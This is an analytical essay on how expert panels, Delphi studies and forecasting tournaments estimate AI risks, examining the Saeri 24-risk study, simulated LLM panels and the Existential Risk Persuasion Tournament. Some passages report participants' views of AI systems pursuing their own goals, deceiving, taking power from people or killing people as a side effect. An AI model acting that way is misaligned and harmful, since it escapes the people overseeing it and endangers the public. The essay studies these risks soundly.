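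This went beyond the evidence. Sackman had not systematically compared Delphi with other forecasting methods, and he acknowledged that he had suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. Goldschmidt (1975) replied that badly run studies do not discredit the method itself. In *In Defense of Delphi* (1975), Coates argued that Sackman had missed Delphi's purpose, which was to help people deliberate about problems they had no adequate models for.

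Gordon and Helmer had anticipated part of the dispute, admitting that many of their questions were ambiguous and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions. But they argued that officials would make long-range plans anyway, and that less systematic ways of consulting experts usually had the same faults to a worse degree. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977) proposes judging a forecast by whether it separates genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. By that standard, rewording the question about machine intelligence was useful even though the predicted date was wrong.

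These replies defend Delphi as a way to organise thinking. They don't answer Sackman's objection to treating the resulting consensus as a reliable forecast.

### Using Delphi to expose disagreement

In 1970, Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi, a version that sets out competing positions and the assumptions behind them instead of seeking consensus. It suits questions about what a government should do, since these may have no single correct answer. Organisers have adapted it freely, and Vicente Oliva (2026), in *The art in policy Delphi practice*, reviewed 164 studies and found no generally accepted framework for running a policy Delphi.

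In a recent example on AI governance in Europe, *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 experts to two rounds in 2024. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, 29 different people in all. Most respondents were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-governmental organisations. Only two people from industry answered the first questionnaire and one the second. The panel's size was typical for a policy Delphi, although a later Delphi study of AI risks had 272 experts.

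For many questions, the experts rated separately how likely and how desirable a development was. For example, 86% considered strong global governance of AI by 2030 desirable or very desirable, but only 28% considered it likely or very likely. And 81% expected AI to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, which almost all of them thought undesirable. A forecast of likelihood alone would have shown the experts' pessimism but not how much they wanted a different result.

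The panelists also agreed on some priorities. Asked what would keep European AI regulation effective as the technology changes, 84% rated enough resources for enforcement as important or very important. Four in five opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, but a panel with more people from AI companies might have answered differently.

Ojanen and colleagues found more consensus than they had expected, but they measured it by adding the answers at two neighbouring points on a five-point scale. When asked whether governments would soon severely restrict the development of larger AI models, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% chose the middle of the scale. The researchers counted this as high consensus, although people who choose the middle may be unsure.

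The study can't show whether the experts came closer to agreement, because the second questionnaire contained mostly new questions and did not include the full results of the first. Seven of the 19 people who answered it were also new. Ojanen and colleagues chose this design to collect a wider range of views.

The written comments showed that experts who gave similar scores for the size of AI's risks often had different risks in mind. Some worried about harm to society in the near or medium term, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, and others about threats to human survival.

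## A Delphi study of 24 AI risks by 272 experts, 2025 to 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries which of 24 risks from AI are most severe, who is most vulnerable to them and who should deal with them. The risks came from a list that MIT researchers had compiled from 74 earlier frameworks, and include discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, unemployment and AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

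The researchers emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to suggest colleagues, drew on their professional networks and let people nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited by email or through a colleague, 163 took part.

Among the experts who named their employer, 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations, 5% for governments and 4% at leading AI companies. About 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Saeri and colleagues do not report how many of the experts were economists, computer scientists or lawyers, or compare the answers of different professions. The study therefore combines the judgments of several fields, but readers cannot tell from it whether the fields disagreed.

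The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. After the first round, the experts could see how others had answered and read their anonymous comments, along with AI-written summaries. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed every round, a much higher share than in the 1964 study.

The paper contains no figures on how far answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell from it whether the panel converged. Some experts did change their minds, including one who read the other comments and raised their rating of schools' vulnerability to problems between interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly". But the survey form was pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

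### Five levels of harm

For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. A rubric described each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
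| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Suppose an expert gives the five levels 5%, 15%, 35%, 25% and 20%. The probability of a catastrophe is then 20%, and the average severity is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.4.

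The experts made forecasts for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The forecasts are conditional on these scenarios and don't estimate how likely either one is.

Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and the average expert claimed about eight of the 24 risks. This rule kept privacy specialists from guessing about bioweapons, but it also meant that different people rated different risks. Differences in severity ratings between risks may therefore partly reflect who rated them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the area they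 work in.

### The results

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
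| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm, through misuse or accident, from AI abilities such as deception or weapons design. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use by people. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems.

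Five risks stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations. Three of them are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

The order of the top five risks means little because their severity scores differ by only 0.05 points. The count of 18 is also uncertain. The interval for false information, for example, extends below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues note that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks across that threshold.

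Readers also cannot simply add up the risks, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed pandemic could count as a dangerous capability, a weapon, a result of competition and a failure of governance. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all described the same event, it could be as low as 21.5%. Given the overlap, the true figure is probably in between. The researchers did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one.

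### Where the experts agreed

Experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. They rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable. They rated companies that develop general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as the most responsible. Among industries, they rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed.

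Saeri and colleagues counted an item as having reached consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly (one supplement gives 50% instead of 60%). Of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this test, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Some of this difference comes from the rule, because a median at the top of the scale means that at least half of the experts chose that answer.

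The researchers consider disagreement about vulnerability mostly factual, so better evidence could reduce it. They see disagreement about responsibility as mostly a matter of values. For example, more data would not settle how responsible regulators are for AI-enabled fraud. One expert rated them minimally responsible, arguing that judges are not responsible for the crimes they punish. Another called regulators' responsibility "extreme" because protecting the public ultimately falls on them.

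Saeri and colleagues did not apply the consensus rule to severity, where experts gave probability distributions instead of single answers. The finding about 18 risks is therefore based on an average. The experts disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic level was.

When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, their lists varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, on only 26.8% of lists, followed by power centralization on 23.5% and disinformation on 22.1%. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5% of lists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth in severity. Everyone chose from all 24 risks, so specialists' different levels of worry about their own areas cannot explain the concern ranking in the same way.

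### What counts as a catastrophe

The most serious problem with the headline is that some of these "catastrophes" have little in common. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 would lose that much in a year out of work, which would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. Another asked whether to measure harm against a world without AI.

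The rubric puts a million deaths and a $100 billion loss at the same threshold, which implies a value of $100,000 per death. US agencies usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At that value, a $100 billion loss is comparable to at most 10,000 deaths, which the rubric classes as severe. Experts may also have focused on different harms, so two people who both said 20% could have had very different events in mind.

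Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, but say that comparing 24 risks requires a common scale, that they adapted the best one they could find, and that agreeing on a better one would take a separate Delphi study. After testing the survey on six experts, they raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some existing harms exceeded the lower figure. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level, and one participant asked where to put them.

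The paper does not explain why several published comments refer to a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion, which is lower than the study's. The commenters argue that scams or cyberattacks already exceed it. The comments are anonymous and may all come from one person, but anyone who used that figure would have given catastrophes too high a probability.

The mitigation scenario was also vague. One expert took it to include mandatory testing before release and limits on computing power, while another wrote of "low-cost steps". Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would sway the answers. They accept that experts probably imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities thus shows that experts expect some policies to help, but a government can't learn from it which ones.

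### An average of beliefs

The percentages are arithmetic means, which a worried minority can raise considerably. Suppose 80 of 100 experts give a catastrophe a 2% chance and the other 20 give it 60%. The mean is 13.6%, although four in five experts put the chance far below 10%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives about 4.6%.

Saeri and colleagues explain in their paper that the study's probabilities summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. According to a heading on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 18 of the 24 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%. That wording sounds like a measurement, but the paper explains that 10% is only a reference level.

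But they also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, and cite guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams. Engineers can apply such risk limits to a particular dam and the people living below it, but it is much less clear how to apply them to an average of beliefs about deaths, lost money and lost privacy.

The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general, because people concerned about AI are more likely to volunteer for a study of its risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that specialists may be less well calibrated than superforecasters. They chose specialists because they thought generalists would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

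### Comparison with forecasting tournaments

Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%. Their panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, about 60 times the top of that range. They attribute the gap to different definitions of catastrophe. One tournament required about 800 million deaths, while their study required one million deaths or a large enough loss of another kind.

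This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the comparison almost useless as a test, because one person could consistently give a 20% chance to a $100 billion loss and a 0.1% chance to 800 million deaths. The gap could also reflect a difference between specialists and forecasters, and these figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers also say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. The Metaculus question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the study's, and its threshold for losses is twice as high. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since estimates of 2% and 20% would fall within it. The researchers suggest adversarial collaboration as a way to work on the disagreements that their study exposed but could not resolve.

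### Language models as panelists

Large Delphi studies take months and need many experts, who are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists panels of simulated experts as a possible supplement or replacement. In these panels, a language model receives a description of an expert and answers as that person would.

An early trial, *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025), used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as both the organiser and every panelist in 12 studies on the future of generative AI. Geopolitical tension and collaboration came up in all 12 studies, and economic inequality in 11. The trial had no human panel or known outcomes for comparison, so this repetition shows what the model tends to write about and gives little reason to trust its forecasts.

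*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 simulated experts in 40 roles, including a macroeconomist and a policy analyst, all played by the same model. The panel's designers expected the variety of roles to improve accuracy. But if the panelists' errors correlate at 0.9, for example, the average of all 50 judgments still has about 90% of a single panelist's expected squared error.

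For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine human experts and five simulated ones judged how AI would change ransomware attacks on small firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%. Total risk is the number of attackers times the attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack, so these gaps compound. Halving every factor except the chance of success cuts the total to an eighth. In some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

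Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, also tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 predicted AI systems' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The predictions became much worse when the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the panels were using relevant information. These results are evidence that the method works on questions close to existing data, but weaker evidence that it works for a catastrophe with no precedent.

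They then repeated three human studies. In one about malware, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5.0 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The models' and human experts' results were further apart on sea-level rise. For 2050 under strong warming, the human experts' median estimate of the contribution from melting ice sheets was 120 mm, and both models' was about 65 mm.

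Simulated panels are useful for finding badly worded questions. In the ransomware study, most simulated panelists multiplied the typical ransom by the chance that a victim pays, although the question asked only for the ransom. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the panelists' written reasoning. After they clarified the question and ran it again, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimate was within 6% of the human median. Organisers could use the same approach to test how much estimates change when "catastrophic" means $20 billion, $100 billion or a million deaths, before they survey 272 people.

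The panels are much less suited to showing whether different fields agree. In the ransomware study, simulated experts with different professional backgrounds but the same model differed by 2.4 points before feedback and 0.5 after it. The same simulated expert on two different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after it. Changing the model mattered more than changing the profession, and the panelists' near-agreement depended on which model the researchers had chosen. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the spread of first-round answers and the differences between models, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow.

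## The 2022 tournament on risks to human survival

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast how likely AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes were to kill a large part or all of humanity by 2100. The organisers combined structured discussion with prizes for accuracy and useful arguments. Delphi studies do not usually offer such prizes.

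Ezra Karger, an economist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for research on superforecasters, applied for funding for the tournament in 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic had drawn attention to risks to human survival, and the philosopher Toby Ord had recently published personal estimates of several of them in his book *The Precipice*. Karger and Tetlock could not find a systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about these risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which they run with Josh Rosenberg, published the tournament's results in 2023.

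### Who took part and how

The tournament's full report counts 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters, although some of the institute's later posts reverse the two numbers. The experts were 32 AI specialists, 15 people who study long-run risks to humanity in general, 12 specialists in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate.

The organisers asked 59 questions, many of them about several dates. Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, on topics such as the cost of training the largest AI system. A "catastrophe" meant that at least 10% of the world's population died within five years. "Extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Neither definition covers a future in which AI systems permanently take power from people but leave most of them alive.

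In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview, Karger describes four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, and people revised again.
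4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Participants made their first forecasts privately and worked in separate teams, precautions that the experiments on group discussion support. They also wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words by Karger's estimate.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be awarded once those dates had passed, as Clancy (2023) explains in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Prizes don't work for questions about 2100, because many of the participants will be dead by then, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already described slow feedback on accuracy as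 a basic obstacle to using tournaments for such questions.

For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the organisers scored those predictions. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but expects the superforecasters to say 1% and the experts 4%. Their score depends on how close 1% and 4% are to the two groups' actual forecasts, and their own 10% forecast doesn't affect it.

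Reciprocal scoring relies on the idea that if everyone else is looking for the right answer, looking for it too is a good way to predict what they will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group that expected neither kind of scoring.

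However, reciprocal scoring gives no reward for being right when everybody else is wrong. A participant with a good but unpopular argument scores higher by predicting that the others will ignore it. If all the groups share an error, the people who can predict that error score highest.

In the tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. This would favour the lower estimates if reciprocal scores predict accuracy over such long periods, but nobody knows whether they do. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may have already known each other's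 views.

The organisers also wanted participants to persuade each other. In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked for explanations that would change other people's views "in the right direction". Participants voted for the teammates whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. Because the votes recorded only what teammates found useful, they can't show whether an argument moved people in the right direction.

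### What the groups forecast

The table gives median forecasts for 2100 from the end of the tournament.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Which experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | All fields |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | All fields |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | AI specialists |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | AI specialists |
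| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | Nuclear specialists |

The 3% estimate for extinction from AI comes from a small group of AI specialists, while the 6% estimate for extinction from any cause comes from experts in all the fields. Subtracting one from the other therefore would not give the risk from everything except AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that, in percentage points, the specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the nuclear specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction was about seven times the superforecasters', and the AI specialists' was about eight times. Karger argues that the ratio matters more when a government multiplies the probability by the expected damage, and that the difference in percentage points matters more when it wants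 to keep a risk below some limit, such as 5%.

Experts were more pessimistic about some risks, but both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. They probably agreed because millions of years of evidence provide a base rate. But participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. Knowledge of AI alone can't explain that pattern. Some people may consider civilisation more fragile than others do.

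The groups disagreed less about the technology. The AI specialists expected "advanced AI", which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected it by 2060. They were much further apart on the economic effects. The specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2–3%. (The forecasts of about 90% for "powerful AI" by 2100 come from a follow-up with 22 participants, not from the tournament itself.)

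A survey after the tournament makes it possible to separate disagreement about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive from disagreement about what would happen if it did. The organisers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption to 1% with it. The experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The two questions defined extinction slightly differently.) Assuming AGI reduced the ratio between the groups' medians only from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived.

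Nevertheless, when the organisers asked the groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### How much the numbers depend on the question

The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public online, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. They then asked again, giving the probabilities of some rare events for comparison, such as death by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

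Neither number seems to be a settled belief. In a later survey, the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely". As of the 2024 interview, the organisers had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. Those groups are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but even a tenfold effect would matter for estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

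The experts and superforecasters had also seen seven earlier estimates by other people, listed in the background material for the AI questions. Four of these were exactly 5%, which may have drawn some answers towards that figure.

### Why few people changed their minds

In the first stage, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 because the specialists lowered their estimates. The specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

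Karger puts little weight even on this change. It is statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, but people on the same team influence each other. News during those months may also have changed some minds. More than half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the change may partly reflect who stayed.

In the teams' written reasons, people with low estimates argued that it would be extremely hard for an AI to kill almost everyone, and that it would have little reason to hunt down isolated tribes or the two million inhabitants of the Sahara. They also expected governments to regulate dangerous systems, and pointed out that earlier predictions about AI had been too optimistic. People with high estimates replied that advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, or kill people as a side effect, for instance by removing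 oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. They expected companies and armies to hand over control to AI because it would be faster and more efficient.

The argument about isolated tribes concerns extinction and is much weaker when applied to a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. That may be one reason the AI specialists' estimate was about six times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe but eight times for extinction.

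Some discussions never reached these arguments. Karger recalls experts who based their forecasts on Ord's book and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants blamed fatigue and the format. One said that the experts and superforecasters met only after months of work, when posting in the forum was no longer required. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. Several would have preferred calls or smaller teams.

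Another objection is that many superforecasters may have been new to the arguments about AI risk. Only 11% of them had spent more than 200 hours on work related to existential risk in the previous year, compared with 44% of the experts. A newcomer who reads a long argument in a busy forum might reasonably wait before changing their mind.

Karger responds to complaints about poor engagement by pointing to the follow-up project. Its participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their views hardly converged. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have changed this. This is a fairly convincing reply to the idea that people only needed more time. It is less convincing about newcomers, because the organisers chose the follow-up's participants for their disagreement, and people with firm views may be harder to persuade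 than people who have just heard of a problem.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not soon be embarrassed by the result. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried others were. But the forecasts could have another explanation, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only in several decades should also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. Participants could also misjudge other people's opinions without misjudging AI.

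The results also depend on who agreed to take part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, members of a movement that has long worked on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This may have raised the experts' median. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to join. Three superforecasters declined because they didn't consider the risks serious, so the less worried superforecasters may be underrepresented too.

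### How the first 38 questions turned out

By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 questions, which covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

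Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities they had given to the actual outcomes.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
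| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low at first. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

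Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, and they were right about AI but wrong about climate technology. Their better results on AI may come from knowledge of the field, or from a general tendency among specialists to expect their own technology to advance quickly. The earlier experiment favours the first explanation, since the machine learning researchers in it improved with experience.

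Individual participants in the tournament did much better than the public but failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing one group over the other. The median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

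### From short-range accuracy to 2100

Superforecasters' records are the main reason to trust them about 2100. Another reason is that extinction also depends on war, government decisions and the limits of weapons, on which AI specialists have no special authority. But most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions with probabilities between 20% and 80%, which is little help in judging whether someone can tell 0.4% from 3%. Even 100 independent events, each given a 1% chance by a forecaster, may not reveal a large error. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, but there is also a 37% chance that none will happen if the true chance is 1%.

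The AI results favour the specialists, who gave each of the four outcomes in the table two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. That is too high, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models affected several of the outcomes, so they were not independent. The results are still a reason to give the specialists more weight on what AI systems will be able to do in a few years.

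This doesn't automatically extend to extinction, but the survey after the tournament roughly indicates how far it should. Going by the group's medians, a superforecaster who concluded from the AI results that AGI would certainly arrive by 2070 would raise their estimate of extinction from about 0.2% to 1%. That is a large change, but the specialists gave 6% on the same assumption. The remaining difference concerns how AI would behave and how people would respond, which no result on a mathematics test can settle.

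The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the long-range risks were all close to zero. Neither skeptics nor people who are concerned can therefore claim that the best forecasters in the tournament shared their view.

However, these correlations don't prove that accuracy is irrelevant. Scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck. If lasting skill explained only 30% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of −0.3 between skill and worry would appear as about −0.16, which a study of this size could easily miss. The questions were also poorly suited to the comparison. The organisers found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had similar median short-range forecasts, so the outcomes can't show which group understands the subject better.

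More questions will resolve in 2030, including some on which the groups differ more. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI, would affirm by then that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. An observer who had trusted both groups equally should favour the experts by 9 to 1 if Bostrom does so, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he does not.

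## Concerned and skeptical experts search for what would change their minds

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration" and promoted the method as an alternative to the usual exchange of critical articles and replies. Researchers who disagree say which results would change their minds before they run a joint test.

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) is an early example of a collaboration between researchers who disagreed. In Kahneman's earlier experiments, people read about a politically active woman and often rated her as more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although the combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. Ralph Hertwig argued that the mistake came partly from the word "and", and that it would disappear if the descriptions were worded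 more clearly and people estimated how many women fit each one. He and Kahneman ran new experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and still interpreted the results differently.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people on both sides of the AI risk debate to look for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds. It took this approach because no experiment can show whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The project followed the institute's 2022 tournament, in which few participants had changed their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the full report, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version.

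### Eleven people on each side

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, suggested the first candidates, and the organisers then searched more widely.

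Over eight weeks, the participants argued in an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. Participants estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

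An "existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, the world's annual output stayed below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or its population stayed below 1 million.

The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy responses to AI, which was attracting much more attention after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Another lowered their forecast because they had come to put more weight on AI taking power without killing everyone, which the definition of existential catastrophe leaves out.

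### Measuring how much a question matters

A good crux has a reasonable chance of happening, and the answer makes a real difference to someone's forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a measure called value of information (VOI):

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here C is the possible crux, U is an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and P(U|C) is someone's probability of the catastrophe if C happens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

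KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10.

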